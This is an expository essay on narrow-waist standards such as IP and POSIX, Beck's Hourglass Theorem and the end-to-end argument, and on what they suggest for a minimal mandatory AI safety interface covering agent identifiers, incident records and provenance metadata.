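# Narrow-waist technical standards as a model for minimal mandatory AI safety interfaces

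## What is a narrow-waist standard, and what would one for AI safety look like?

A narrow-waist standard is a small set of common rules that sits between many suppliers of something and many users of it. Each supplier and user adapts to the rules once, and then any supplier can serve any user. The best-known case is the Internet Protocol (IP), which carries data between the world's computer networks. Another is POSIX, a standard for the requests that programs make to an operating system. The name refers to a picture of an hourglass with the common rules at its waist.

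Regulators, accident investigators, online services and makers of safety tools face what looks like a similar problem with AI systems. They may need to know which AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by operating other software) is acting, what happened when one caused harm, or where a model came from, but mostly only the developers and the systems themselves can supply this information. A law could specify the form of that information without dictating how AI systems are designed. How useful IP and POSIX are as models for such a law depends on what the two standards do.

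### Layers and the hourglass

Engineers manage complicated systems by dividing them into layers. Each layer provides a service to the one above it and uses the service of the one below, and an interface is the set of rules for how two neighbouring layers interact. Someone writing an email program can therefore ignore whether messages travel by copper wire, glass fibre or radio. Electropedia's *interface standard* (2013), an entry in an international vocabulary of electrical terms, defines this type of standard as covering only compatibility at the points where products or systems connect, which leaves the internal design to the maker.

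*On the Hourglass Model* (Beck, 2016) defines an hourglass as a system in which everything above one layer, the waist, can reach the resources below only through that layer. Beck took the term "spanning layer" for the waist from David Clark, one of the internet's early designers, whose account appeared in the National Research Council's *The Unpredictable Certainty* (1997). In Clark's account, everyone at or above the waist follows the same standard, while each technology below it translates the standard into its own terms. The technologies below the waist are its supports, and the things people build above it are its uses.

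Three years earlier, a National Research Council committee had drawn the hourglass with IP at the waist in *Realizing the Information Future* (1994). The committee explained that the narrow waist lets people build applications without following changes in network technology, and build networks without knowing what the applications are. It also thought this separation protected competition, because it stops a network provider from limiting customers to the services it favours. The committee's precedent was the telephone network, which engineers had designed for voice. Others could later add fax machines and data modems because the basic service was clearly defined.

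Nobody has settled who first drew the hourglass. On a mailing list for internet history, Russell (2019), in *Hourglass model question*, traced it to a margarita glass drawn in 1979 around the time of a committee meeting on Open Systems Interconnection, a rival family of network standards. In the same thread, Walden (2019) pointed to a diagram of layered protocols in a 1975 paper on ARPANET, the internet's predecessor. Fidler (2019) found the hourglass itself in a May 1990 talk at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains most internet protocols. One participant knew of no version with IP at the waist before the 1994 report, but Touch (2019) recalled seeing such versions long before then.

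The hourglass drawing circulated for decades before anyone tried to prove that the design works. Beck complained that people are tempted to draw the hourglass and write a favourite interface at the waist without arguing why many supports and many uses should follow. One of his examples is the Grid, a scheme for sharing research computers. Its promoters advertised a "thin waist", although it required every user and every machine to hold a certificate from an approved authority. An hourglass with "AI safety" at the waist is open to the same complaint until someone explains why it would have many supports and many uses.

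The word "hourglass" also has looser meanings. *The Headless Firm* (2026), for instance, uses it for a way of organising a company, with personalised services for customers at the top, competing specialist AI agents at the bottom and a thin coordinating protocol between them. An "hourglass model" of a firm or its management does not necessarily describe a technical standard, let alone a legal one.

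### What IP and POSIX promise

IP moves small blocks of data, called packets, between computers across networks that may have nothing else in common. The specification, *Internet Protocol* (Postel, 1981), describes each step. A program hands its data to the IP software on its own machine, which adds a header containing the addresses of the sender and the destination. The local network then wraps the packet in whatever form it uses. At each gateway between two networks, software strips off the old wrapper, reads the destination address and wraps the packet again for the next network. IP does not acknowledge receipt or resend lost packets, and it checks for errors in the header but not in the data. Engineers call this "best-effort" delivery because arrival is not guaranteed. Programs that need reliable delivery get it from a further protocol above the waist, usually TCP. Systems Approach's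 *Narrow Waists and Big Ideas* argues that the beauty of the design is that it solved one problem, worldwide addressing and routing, and left everything else, including security, to other people.

POSIX, short for Portable Operating System Interface, does a comparable job inside a single computer. An operating system controls the machine's files, memory and running programs, and an application must use a function call to open a file. POSIX defines a common set of such calls and what each must do. The Open Group, an industry body that develops the standard jointly with the engineering association IEEE, lists "Interface, Not Implementation" among its principles, meaning that the standard does not specify how a system should carry out any function. A programmer can therefore translate the same source code for any conforming system, although the translated program may not run on another. Software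 that imitates such a system on top of an entirely different one can also conform. The developers kept the mandatory core as small as they could and made further capabilities optional extensions. The core excludes system administration and, in the 2017 edition that IEEE (2024) describes, graphics and database management.

A layer is thin when it requires little of the systems that support it compared with everything those systems do. Its specification can still be long, because stating even a modest requirement unambiguously can take many pages. The 2024 edition of POSIX from IEEE, for example, runs to 4,107 pages.

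### Twenty adapters or nine connections

The economic case for a waist is that it can reduce the number of adapters, small programs that translate one format into another. Suppose that five AI developers each record accidents in their own format, and that four organisations (a regulator, an accident investigator, an insurer and a public database) each need to read all the records. This could require up to 5 × 4 = 20 adapters. With a shared format, each developer writes one connection to it and each reader writes one from it, for a total of 5 + 4 = 9. In general, M suppliers and N users need up to M × N adapters without a shared format and M + N connections with one. *Narrow Waists Can Be Interior or Exterior* (2023), an essay on a software project's blog, describes the gain as M × N worth of functionality without M × N worth of code.

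The gap widens as the numbers grow. A sixth developer adds four adapters in the first arrangement and one connection in the second. With only two suppliers and two users, a shared format saves nothing, because both arrangements need four links. A lone regulator facing five developers also gains nothing, since it can name its own format and receive five feeds. The case for a shared AI layer therefore depends on there being several independent readers and on the format holding what they need. If the format omits a fact that the insurer requires, the insurer must get it from each of the five developers separately, which again takes five adapters.

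The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI developer Anthropic released in November 2024, already saves work in this way by giving AI agents one format for calling outside tools. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) reports that each pairing of agent and tool might previously have had its own way of interacting, and that MCP now has more than 170,000 supported tools. But MCP is meant to help agents complete tasks, not to tell outsiders who is responsible for an agent or what went wrong.

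### A safety interface and three other kinds of rule

A safety interface is a fixed format and a few duties for passing safety-relevant information between AI developers or systems and outsiders, without dictating how the systems are built. It is easy to confuse with other kinds of regulation, but the differences are easier to see in the case of a hypothetical AI agent that pays invoices for small businesses.

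A performance standard would set how safe the agent must be, for example by allowing no more than one misdirected payment in a million. *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* (2020) gives the usual definition, in which the regulator sets the target and the firm decides how to reach it. A process standard would govern how the developer manages risk, by requiring it to list the ways payments could be misdirected, plan against them and revise the plan every year. Coglianese and Lazer, in *Management-Based Regulation*, studied such rules in food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection, where the law requires firms to plan towards a public goal but gives them leeway in how they reach it. Licensing would forbid the developer to offer the agent until an authority had approved the firm or the product.

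A safety interface would do none of this. It might require the agent to show an identifier when it orders a payment, and the developer to file a record in a set format when a payment goes to the wrong place. A developer whose agent misdirects every tenth payment could still comply fully if its records were honest. The main limit of the idea is that the interface itself makes no payment safer, although the information may allow a bank to block the agent or a regulator to prosecute.

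In practice, these categories overlap. A regulator enforcing a performance standard needs failure counts, which incident records could supply, and a licensing authority could require developers to use the interface as a condition of approval. The interface is hardest to separate from process rules. A developer can report only the failures it notices, so a duty to report raises the question of whether it must also monitor for them, and a duty to monitor concerns how the firm runs its business. Anyone who wants to keep the layer thin has to decide how far these duties should extend.

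### Three candidates

Three kinds of information are the candidates for such a layer. An agent identifier is a unique label for an AI agent, or for one running copy of it (an instance), that others can see and look up. A bank that receives an order from an agent could use the label to find the accountable party, the person or organisation that answers for what the agent does. An incident record is a structured report of harm or a near miss involving an AI system. If developers all record the same few facts in the same form, investigators can compare cases from different firms and see whether a failure recurs. Provenance metadata records where a model or its output came from and what others have done to it since. A hospital choosing a diagnostic model could use this metadata to learn which earlier model the product is based on and who modified it.

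For all three, AI developers and their systems are the supports, because they must supply the information. Regulators, investigators, services and safety tools are the uses. An AI agent therefore sits below the waist of a safety interface, even though on the internet it is an application that runs above IP. It can hold both positions because, as Beck pointed out, many hourglasses can coexist within one system, one for every layer that somebody might choose as the waist.

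### "Mandatory" and "minimal" are separate claims

Proposing a minimal mandatory interface means claiming that the layer should guarantee only what an agreed list of necessary uses requires, and separately that the law should compel developers to supply it. Beck noted that people often confuse the hourglass with the idea of a standard that some authority enforces, although the analysis of a layer is the same whether or not anyone enforces it.

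The argument for minimality is that the less a layer promises, the more kinds of systems can supply it, which Beck states as a theorem. Neither the theorem nor the best-known examples give a reason to make a standard mandatory. Bucknall and colleagues attribute the success of both internet and agent protocols to soft power and network effects, in which each adopter gains more as others join, rather than to mandates. A case for a mandate therefore has to show that these incentives are missing. This is plausibly true of incident records. A network that adopted IP could reach all the others, whereas a developer that files a candid account of its own failure gains little and may help a competitor or a plaintiff. The case is less clear for agent identifiers, since banks and websites could refuse to deal with agents that lack them, which would make identifiers worth having without any law.

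Making a standard compulsory weakens part of the argument for keeping it minimal. In *Minimal Sufficiency and AI Governance*, a Communications of the ACM article on how his theorem bears on AI rules, Beck applies the principle of minimality to regulation because needlessly strong rules risk narrower acceptance and a shorter life. He also observes that regulations may hope to change the world, while voluntary standards must take it as it is, so a legislator might conclude that a compulsory layer can ask for more. The risk of narrower acceptance does matter less when firms cannot refuse, but the risk of a shorter life remains, because everyone may be stuck with an outdated rule until lawmakers change it. Compulsion also has limits. If a model runs on private computers with no central operator, a duty to report every failure applies to nobody, even if the law sets a penalty.

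Beck admitted that people can disagree about what is necessary and what is only desirable. Someone who wants the incident record to include a full account of how the developer trained the model would have to name a use that fails without it and persuade the others that this use belongs on the list of necessary uses.

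## Why does promising less let a shared layer spread further?

A supplier that can keep a long list of promises can also keep a shorter list drawn from it, and some suppliers can keep only the shorter one. A shared layer that drops a promise therefore loses no possible suppliers and may gain some. But dropping a promise never makes a new use possible, and it may rule out an existing one. Beck's Hourglass Theorem states both facts. Lost uses matter as much as gained suppliers when lawmakers decide what an AI safety interface should contain, so the hourglass is not simply an argument for minimalism.

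### The Hourglass Theorem

Beck treats a layer's specification as a theory in the logician's sense, a set of statements that must hold for anything that provides the layer. For an arithmetic service, one statement might be that (A + 1) + B always equals (A + B) + 1. For a safety interface, it might be that no two agents share a label. One specification is weaker than another if all of its statements follow logically from the other's. "Every agent has a unique label" is weaker than "every agent has a unique label and a named owner" because the second implies the first. By this definition every specification is weaker than itself, so Beck writes "strictly weaker" when the implication holds in only one direction.

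He then defines what it means to build one layer on another. A specification S implements a specification T, by means of a program P, if P meets T whenever it runs on something that meets S. In this sense, IP implements reliable delivery by means of TCP software.

This relation defines two sets. The possible supports of S, written pre(S), are everything on which some acceptable program could build S. The possible uses of S, written post(S), are everything that some acceptable program could build on S. A program may be too large or clumsy to be acceptable. Beck does not say which programs qualify, and he notes that the answer changes as hardware and software improve.

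The theorem is that if S1 is weaker than S2, then:

- pre(S1) ⊇ pre(S2), meaning that every possible support of the stronger specification is also a possible support of the weaker one;
- post(S1) ⊆ post(S2), meaning that every possible use of the weaker specification is also a possible use of the stronger one.

The proof starts with any support of S2, which some program uses to implement S2. The promises of S1 follow from those of S2, so the same program also implements S1. Similarly, for any use of S1, some program delivers it by relying only on the promises of S1. S2 includes all of those promises, so the program also works on S2. Beck's 2016 draft only sketches the lemmas behind these steps, but they are hard to dispute given the definitions.

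Beck (2022) cautions in *Exposed Buffer Architecture* that weakening a layer may leave either set unchanged, so a designer who removes a promise may not gain any supports. Beck also cautions that the theorem is about what people could build, which may be very different from what they have built.

Weakness cannot be the only goal, because every system could support an empty specification, but it would help no one. Beck therefore adds a set N of necessary uses, which the designers require the layer to serve. A specification S is sufficient if post(S) contains all of N, and minimally sufficient if, in addition, no strictly weaker specification is sufficient. N cannot be derived by logic alone, so the designers have to choose it. Beck considers this choice the most consequential step in designing a layer, and he expects people to press for their own applications to be included, since a use left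 out may turn out to be impossible.

### Labels, owners and logs

Suppose lawmakers are considering three specifications for AI agents. Specification A requires each agent to have a unique label. B also requires an accountable party whom others can reach. C requires everything in B plus a complete log of the agent's actions. Of the four developers who supply agents, all can meet A, three can meet B and one can meet C. Outsiders want to count incidents, notify the owner of a malfunctioning agent and work out the cause of an accident.

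| Specification | Requires | Developers able to meet it | Uses it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unique label | 4 of 4 | Count incidents |
| B | Label and reachable accountable party | 3 of 4 | Count incidents; notify the owner |
| C | Label, accountable party and complete action log | 1 of 4 | Count incidents; notify the owner; reconstruct the cause |

As the specification grows stronger from A to B to C, the number of possible supports falls from four to three to one, while the number of possible uses rises from one to two to three. If the necessary uses, N, are counting incidents and notifying owners, then A is insufficient, B is minimally sufficient, and C is stronger than it needs to be. If N contains only counting, A is minimally sufficient. If lawmakers decide that reconstructing causes is also necessary, only C is sufficient, and three of the four developers cannot take part. The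 developers and their agents are the same in every case, so the choice of N determines which specification is minimally sufficient before anyone drafts a technical rule.

B is minimal only among the specifications being compared. A rule that required a reachable accountable party only for agents that can spend money would be weaker than B, and it would be sufficient if nobody ever needed to notify the owners of other agents. A rule that required a label and a log but no accountable party would be neither weaker nor stronger than B. Beck acknowledges in *Minimal Sufficiency*, a Communications of the ACM blog post, that many specifications cannot be compared by logical strength, and he recommends the test mainly for closely related versions of one service.

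The list of necessary uses also treats each use as all or nothing. In Beck's refinement, the designers give each set of uses a value and may accept a weaker layer if the loss is small. In the example, they might prefer A to B if the fourth developer's agents caused most of the incidents and few owners acted on a warning. This is closer to how a regulator would think, although Beck admits people may disagree about the values.

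Finding the weakest layer that serves a set of uses is hard, even when people agree on the uses. *Interoperable Convergence of Storage, Networking, and Computation* (2017) describes deliberately creating a minimally sufficient layer as "exceedingly difficult". Weakness also doesn't explain why IP and the Unix operating system, from which POSIX derives, have served so many uses that their designers never had in mind. Beck finds this unsettling, since his theorem implies that weakening the waist tends to limit the variety of what can be built above it. He explains the success of IP and Unix by their designers' choice of a few independent operations that combine freely. Unix, for example, has a command called fork that only copies a running program, and separate commands change the copy's properties. Ordinary programmers could therefore write their own command-line interpreters, something that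 had often required special privileges on earlier systems.

A safety interface could similarly have uses that nobody listed as necessary. If incident records quote agent labels in a standard form, an insurer can add up the failures of a single agent. The insurer can't do this if every developer writes the label differently, even if the records contain just as much information.

### What a mandate changes

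The theorem applies whether C is voluntary or mandatory, since one developer in four can comply in either case, but the consequences are very different. Under a voluntary standard, the other three would not adopt C and would go on selling agents, so investigators would have logs from one developer. If C were law, those three would have to build logging systems, leave the market or break the law.

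A mandate that is too strong can even yield less information than a weak one. Suppose the law requires B, and the fourth developer, which can meet A but not B, keeps operating illegally. It is unlikely to send the regulator half of the required information, because that would reveal the offence. The regulator's count then omits this developer's incidents, although A would have been enough to include them.

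A supporter of the stronger law could reply that the set of possible supports is not fixed. A developer with no logs today might pay to add them by next year if it faced a penalty. Beck's model allows for this, because the set of acceptable programs can change. But the model doesn't include costs, so lawmakers can't use it to distinguish a developer that cannot comply from one that would rather not. They would need to find this out before choosing between B and C.

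Some uses may not need the shared layer at all. In Beck's model the waist is the only route to what lies below, so a use that the waist cannot serve is impossible. The law usually allows other routes. For example, a court can order a developer to produce its logs after a serious accident even if the routine interface does not carry them. Leaving "reconstruct the cause" out of N, the set of necessary uses, would then make investigations slower and more expensive but would not prevent them. A thin mandatory layer is therefore easier to defend than a thin layer in Beck's strict sense.

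### From possible to adopted

The paper *Complexity and the Global Governance of AI* urged policymakers to strengthen every layer of the system that holds AI developers accountable. Beck responded with an essay in *Communications of the ACM* that warned against this preference for strong rules. He thought voluntary standards needed the most restraint, because every developer has a say in them and can ignore them with little consequence.

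Part of this disagreement is about the word "strong". The policy paper appears to use it for rules that effectively hold developers to account, while Beck uses it for rules that are logically demanding. A law could require only a unique label and heavily fine anyone who omits it, while a voluntary code could demand complete logs and have no penalties. The theorem is a reason to think hard about what a rule requires, but it doesn't address how large the fine should be.

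Beck's advice also goes beyond the theorem, which does not prove that weaker rules will win wider acceptance and last longer, though that is a sensible presumption. Avramopoulos (2012), in *Architectural innovation*, used game theory to study why better internet protocols so often fail to spread. Many are worthwhile only if enough other people adopt them too. Early adopters risk wasting their investment, so cautious people may all stay with the old protocol even though they would all gain by switching together. Making the new protocol weaker would not remove this risk.

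Avramopoulos proposed insuring early adopters against the possibility that nobody follows. In principle, the offer could persuade people to adopt even if nobody bought the insurance. A mandate can offer similar reassurance, because each developer knows that its rivals must adopt the standard too. Agent labels could face the same obstacle if banks wait for more agents to have labels before checking them, while developers wait for more banks to check labels before supplying them. So there may be a case for a mandate, but it rests on the difficulty of coordinating rather than on the Hourglass Theorem.

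Security is a more serious omission. Beck acknowledges in his post for Communications of the ACM that formal specifications often leave out security and performance, and that the preference for weakness therefore holds only in general. For example, a rule that every agent must show a label is weaker than a rule that it must also prove the label is its own, so more developers can meet it. But the weaker rule is useless for tracing a fraudster who copies somebody else's label. The theorem does not favor the weaker rule if N includes tracing fraudsters, but if designers forget to list that use, applying the theorem will lead them towards a layer that is easy to abuse.

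### The end-to-end argument

Network engineers had an older reason for leaving functions out of shared layers. Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984), in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, considered a program that copies a file from one computer to another. The disk may misread the file, software may garble it in memory, the network may lose or alter a packet, and either computer may crash. A network that guarantees perfect delivery removes only one of these dangers. The program must still check the finished copy, for example by comparing its checksum (a short number calculated from the file's contents) with the original's. This check also catches the network's errors, so the network's guarantee only reduces how often the program has to copy the file again.

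The end-to-end argument generalises from such cases. A network cannot perform a function completely and correctly on its own if the function needs knowledge that only the applications at its ends have. Saltzer and colleagues described how programmers at MIT relied on the network to protect their data. The network checked every packet on each hop between gateways, but nothing protected the data while a gateway was storing it. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes roughly once in every million bytes and corrupted some of an operating system's source files. The owners had to repair the files by hand from old printed listings.

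Beck supports the same design for a different reason. Saltzer and colleagues argued that the network could not do all the error checking, while Beck argues that requiring error checks in IP would exclude some networks. Taking them out makes IP weaker, so more kinds of network can support it. IP keeps all its uses because programs above the waist can do the checking.

"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" notes that ARPANET confirmed the delivery of each message, but applications found this of little use because they wanted to know whether the recipient had acted on it. The same reasoning applies to AI agents. Suppose a bank warns an agent's owner that the agent is making suspicious payments. A safety interface could confirm that the warning arrived, but the bank wants to know whether the owner has stopped the agent, and only the owner can confirm that. There is little point in making the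 shared layer guarantee delivery if the bank must ask the owner anyway.

Saltzer and colleagues presented their argument as a guideline with exceptions. If a network loses one packet in a hundred, a long file is very unlikely to arrive intact, so some error correction inside the network saves a lot of time. They also accepted that a network might encrypt all traffic to stop a misbehaving user or program from leaking information.

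The exception for misbehaviour is central to AI safety. Leaving a function to the ends works when the people there want it done, as when they copy a file between their computers. But a developer with a failure to hide does not want a complete incident record. An investigator can check a filed record for errors but has nothing to check if the developer never files one. The end-to-end argument therefore supports letting investigators analyse incidents, but not letting developers decide whether to report them.

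### Waists that nobody designed

A waist may also form without anybody deciding what it should promise. Akhshabi and Dovrolis, in *The Evolution of Layered Protocol Stacks Leads to an Hourglass-Shaped Architecture*, presented a computer simulation called EvoArch at a networking conference in 2011. It represents each protocol as a point in one of several layers, with links to the protocols it uses in the layer below and to those that use it in the layer above. The standard version starts with ten layers of ten protocols. In every round, the program does the following:

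1. It adds new protocols, about 5% of the current total, to layers chosen at random.
2. It links them at random to protocols above and below. A protocol near the bottom has a high chance of gaining each possible user in the next layer, and this chance falls steadily towards the top.
3. It calculates each protocol's value as the sum of the values of its direct users. Protocols in the top layer have a value of 1.
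4. It looks for competitors. A protocol has a competitor if another one in its layer shares at least 60% of its users.
5. It deletes some protocols that have more valuable competitors. If r is a protocol's value divided by that of its strongest competitor, the chance of deletion is e^(−r/(1−r)) for r below 1, and zero otherwise.

By this formula, a protocol worth half as much as its strongest competitor has a 37% chance of being deleted in each round, and one worth nine-tenths as much has about a 0.01% chance.

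Akhshabi and Dovrolis ran the simulation 1,000 times. After 100 rounds, the median score was almost 0.95, where 1 is a perfect hourglass. When they varied all the settings at random within chosen ranges, 68% of the runs still scored above 0.9. The hourglass forms because competition is harshest in the middle. Protocols near the top are specialised and rarely share users. Those near the bottom share nearly all their users, so their values are similar and few disappear. In the middle, some protocols by chance gain many more users than their neighbours and displace them.

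The simulated protocols in EvoArch have links but no content, so none guarantees more or less than another, and logical weakness plays no part in how a waist forms. If EvoArch is even roughly right, becoming a waist is not evidence that a format is minimal.

It is not strong evidence of quality either. In a further experiment, Akhshabi and Dovrolis multiplied each protocol's value by a random quality score between 0.8 and 1. In about 30% of the runs, the longest-lived protocol at the waist came from the lower half of the quality range. The range was narrow, so the experiment does not show that a very bad protocol could last longest. But in Georgia Tech's *Study Shows How the Internet's Architecture Got its Hourglass Shape* (2011), Dovrolis concluded more generally that survivors are often lower-quality protocols "created early and with just the right set of connections". A government that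 made the most popular AI incident format compulsory might be choosing the one that came first.

The simulation divided readers. *Hourglass paper at SIGCOMM ’11* (2011), a blog post by a co-chair of the committee that accepted the paper, calls the paper easily the most discussed in the conference's hallways. Critics complained that the model did not resemble reality and that it was bad science to build a model to produce an answer known in advance. Akhshabi and Dovrolis printed similar comments from their anonymous reviewers. One reviewer thought the world needed a single system of addresses and IP supplied one, which would explain the single protocol at the waist without evolution. Another denied that the internet is an hourglass, because many tunnels and private networks cut across its layers.

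Akhshabi and Dovrolis replied that such explanations account for a single protocol in one layer but not for the widening above and below it. They also pointed to results they had not built into the model, such as the long survival of a few protocols at the waist. This is a fair defence of the model as a demonstration that competition can produce an hourglass, but it does little to show that competition produced the internet's hourglass, especially since they found the settings that match the internet partly by trial and error.

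In *The Hourglass Effect in Hierarchical Dependency Networks*, Sabrin and Dovrolis (2017) looked for hourglass shapes in two pieces of software, the metabolism of two species, and the citations between US Supreme Court cases on abortion and on pension disputes. For each network, they looked for the smallest set of points that almost all paths from inputs to outputs pass through, and compared its size with that in a version of the network without intermediate steps. All the networks had an hourglass shape to some degree. However, Sabrin and Dovrolis explained this by a tendency to reuse existing parts of similar complexity, so their results show that hourglasses are common without confirming the rules of EvoArch.

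Competition of either kind depends on people wanting to use what others have built. A popular tool protocol for AI agents could become a waist in this way. An incident format is less likely to, because developers gain so little from filing candid records.

### What keeps a thin layer thin

A shared protocol can also cut one cost and leave a larger one behind. *The Headless Firm* models companies that buy work from many specialised AI agents through a common protocol. Its authors, Klein and Wieczorek, founded a company that builds infrastructure for such arrangements, so they have an interest in the conclusion. In their model, the protocol saves connections just as a shared incident format would, and the cost of checking the agents' work then decides whether the arrangement lasts. For a task that involves k agents, this cost is

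b·k^γ + d·q·k²

where b and d are constants. The exponent γ is low when companies can reuse the same tests for many agents. The fraction q is the share of the agents whose work must be consistent with one another's. The thin layer keeps its advantage if γ is below 1 and q stays low.

With b and d equal to 1 and γ equal to 0.5, checking four independent agents costs 2 units and checking sixteen costs 4. If half of the agents in each task must agree with one another, the costs rise to 10 and 132. Klein and Wieczorek's formula implies that the cost eventually grows with the square of the number of agents in a task, even if q is constant. The formula is therefore stricter than the condition they state, which is that the arrangement fails when q grows in proportion to the number of agents available. Such growth could not continue for long, because q is a fraction and never exceeds 1.

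They expect thin layers to work well for research and for tasks where a person can undo a mistake, and to fail for safety-critical control systems and core financial ledgers. They have not tested the model, and they assume that γ is below 1 without deriving it. Still, the distinction between connecting and checking is useful for AI incidents. If five agents from different developers contribute to one accident, an investigator can read all five records if they share a common format, but may still have to compare all ten pairs of records to find out which agent misled which.

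Klein and Wieczorek also warn of a "thick waist", in which whoever runs the protocol controls identity, routing, reputation or pricing and becomes a gatekeeper. They call a layer "thin" when it leaves its operator little discretion, whereas Beck uses the word for a layer that promises little. An agent identifier with a single short field would be thin in Beck's sense but thick in Klein and Wieczorek's if one company could decide which agents received identifiers and what they paid.

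## How did IP and POSIX spread, and what did leaving security out cost?

IP and POSIX became narrow waists partly because they guarantee little. IP also spread because US government agencies funded it and ordered their own networks to use it, while POSIX was helped by starting as a written record of what rival versions of Unix already had in common. The omissions that made IP easy to adopt also left it with no way to verify who sent a packet, and engineers have spent decades adding protections around it. Some of these protections are now in general use, but others cover less than a tenth of what they should.

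### Linking networks that had little in common

In 1972 Robert Kahn joined DARPA, the US defence research agency behind ARPANET, and began planning to connect ARPANET to networks that sent packets by radio and satellite. ARPANET's protocol, the Network Control Protocol (NCP), could not do this. As Kahn explained in Telepolis' *Celebrating the Birthday of the Internet*, NCP could only address an output line on ARPANET, so a sender could not specify a machine on another network connected to that line. NCP also treated any loss as a breakdown, but a packet radio could lose packets in a tunnel, behind a mountain or because of jamming.

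*A Brief History of the Internet* (Leiner, Cerf and colleagues, 1997) lists the rules Kahn started from. No network should have to change internally to join. Delivery would be best-effort, and the source would resend whatever got lost. The gateways between networks would keep no information about individual conversations, and nobody would control operations globally. Kahn is a co-author, so this is the participants' own account.

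Kahn and Vint Cerf first described a single protocol, TCP, whose early version offered only reliable delivery in the right order. *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols* (Clark, 1988) describes two uses that this did not suit. In a live conversation, a brief silence can replace lost speech, but waiting for the network to resend it disrupts everything that follows. A tool for repairing a faulty computer remotely has to work with whatever gets through, because insisting on perfect delivery may mean that nothing arrives. The designers therefore split the protocol into TCP, which kept the reliability, and IP, which handled only addressing and forwarding individual packets.

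This looks like an exception to Beck's Hourglass Theorem, by which a weaker layer can never have more possible uses than a stronger one. However, a layer that always waits for missing packets does not guarantee prompt delivery of the others, so reliable delivery is not simply the stronger guarantee when delay matters. Clark mentions commercial networks built to the X.25 standard, which guaranteed delivery and had no way to turn the guarantee off. IP ran over them but could not offer a faster, less reliable service there.

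IP assumes very little about the networks below it. According to Clark, a network must carry packets of a reasonable size, perhaps at least 100 bytes, with reasonable but imperfect reliability, and it needs some form of addressing if it links more than two points. It need not deliver packets in order, prioritize some over others or report its own failures. If IP had required these services, engineers would have had to build them again for every kind of network. Because TCP handles reliability, they only had to write the software for it once for each kind of computer.

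Working software came before the final standard. DARPA paid teams at Stanford, University College London and the engineering firm BBN to write their own versions of TCP, and within about a year the three could communicate. Clark credits repeated building and testing for the emphasis on single packets and the separation of IP from TCP, neither of which was in the original proposal. When some people thought TCP was too big for a personal computer, Clark's group at MIT wrote a compact version that ran on one. DARPA also paid the University of California, Berkeley, to include the protocols in its version of Unix. Many computer scientists used that system every day, and Leiner and colleagues consider this one of the main reasons the protocols spread.

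### The switch of 1 January 1983

ARPANET had a fixed deadline for replacing NCP with the new protocols. Postel (1981), in *NCP/TCP Transition Plan*, announced that NCP would go out of service on 1 January 1983 and that every organisation with a computer on the network had to begin converting it by January 1982. In the meantime, a few relay machines running both protocols would pass email, files and remote logins between converted and unconverted computers.

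Postel estimated the burden on these relays by multiplying the number of machines that had only the old protocol by the number that had only the new one. The number of adapters needed without a shared format grows by the same multiplication. In Postel's projection, which he called speculative, the product peaked at 85 × 45 = 3,825 in September 1982 and fell to zero by the end of the year, while the network grew from 200 machines to 250. If the first 200 machines had been split evenly between the two protocols, the product would have been 100 × 100 = 10,000. Most machines avoided the problem by running both protocols for a while.

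ARPANET's operators also had a technical means of enforcing the deadline. When people claimed that there was no technical way to make anyone abandon NCP, Postel replied, in a message reproduced in Living Internet's *TCP/IP Internet Protocol*, that a simple change to the software in the network's switches would do it. According to BTW Media, the operators did make the switches reject NCP traffic, but they granted exceptions with expiry dates, and measurements that February still gave uneven results. Bärwolff (2009), in *NCP to TCP/IP Transition*, put the transition at more than a year, ending in mid-1983, and questioned the usual description of it as a one-day change.

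Bucknall and colleagues' explanation that network effects drove adoption, rather than mandates, fits IP's later growth better than its beginnings. The Defense Department had made TCP/IP standard for all its packet networks, and in 1985 the National Science Foundation made it mandatory for NSFNET, its university network. The foundation spent $200 million on NSFNET between 1986 and 1995. According to Leiner and colleagues, the program's funding and openness, along with the quality of the protocols, helped TCP/IP displace or marginalise most other long-distance network protocols by 1990.

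The Defense Department required TCP/IP in many of its purchases but gave vendors little help in building it, and the requirement alone did not produce good products. In 1985, 250 vendor employees attended a three-day workshop with 50 of TCP/IP's inventors and experimenters. In 1988, 50 companies showed their products working together at a trade fair.

The 1983 changeover is evidence that a mandate can establish a narrow waist, but under unusually favourable conditions. The network had a few hundred machines and a single sponsor that controlled its switches, and the replacement protocol already worked. A legislature that required a safety interface for AI agents would own neither the agents nor the networks that carry their traffic.

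### POSIX and the programs that go around it

POSIX had an easier start because the operating systems that had to support it were closely related. By the early 1980s Unix had split into versions different enough that moving programs between them was troublesome. The standard, first published in 1988, mostly codified features these versions had already developed. An article from USENIX, a computing systems research association, dates the basic file operations to 1969, pipes (which pass data from one program to another) to 1973 and network connections to 1983. Threads, which let one program do several things at once, reached POSIX in 1995.

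*POSIX Abstractions in Modern Operating Systems* (Atlidakis, Andrus and colleagues, 2016) measured how much of the POSIX standard modern software still used. Of the standard's 1,177 functions, Apple's OS X implemented all, the Linux system Ubuntu 94.7% and Android 69.7%. The paper also examined 1.1 million free Android apps, of which about 374,000 contained code that could call the functions directly. None of these 374,000 apps linked to 114 of the functions Android implemented, and at most 1% linked to each of about 364 others.

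They also ran 45 popular Android apps by hand on a tablet and recorded calls to the POSIX functions. One function, ioctl, accounted for only 0.5% of the calls but 16% of the processor time spent on them, more than any other. POSIX includes ioctl as an extension point that lets programs send device-specific commands. Developers had come to rely on it for graphics, sound and other features missing from the standard. A program can therefore use a POSIX function and still depend on one manufacturer's system.

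Some of the researchers had run into this problem when they built software to run iPhone apps on Android. They expected the work to be fairly simple because the two systems implement similar POSIX functions. But the ioctl commands were so different that they gave up translating at the POSIX level and translated calls to the graphics and sound libraries instead. An AI incident record could develop the same weakness if it had an open field for "other information". Every developer could file a valid record while putting the most useful facts in that field in a private format.

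Most of the apps in the study used POSIX indirectly, through large Android, Apple or Ubuntu libraries. Where POSIX didn't meet their needs, these systems had replaced its functions with their own. Android, for example, implemented only 11 of the 34 functions for communication between programs and used a system called Binder instead. The replacements solved similar problems in incompatible ways, so the fragmentation that POSIX was meant to end had returned in the layer above it. But the study covered only consumer apps, and those apps still constantly used common POSIX functions, such as those that allocate memory.

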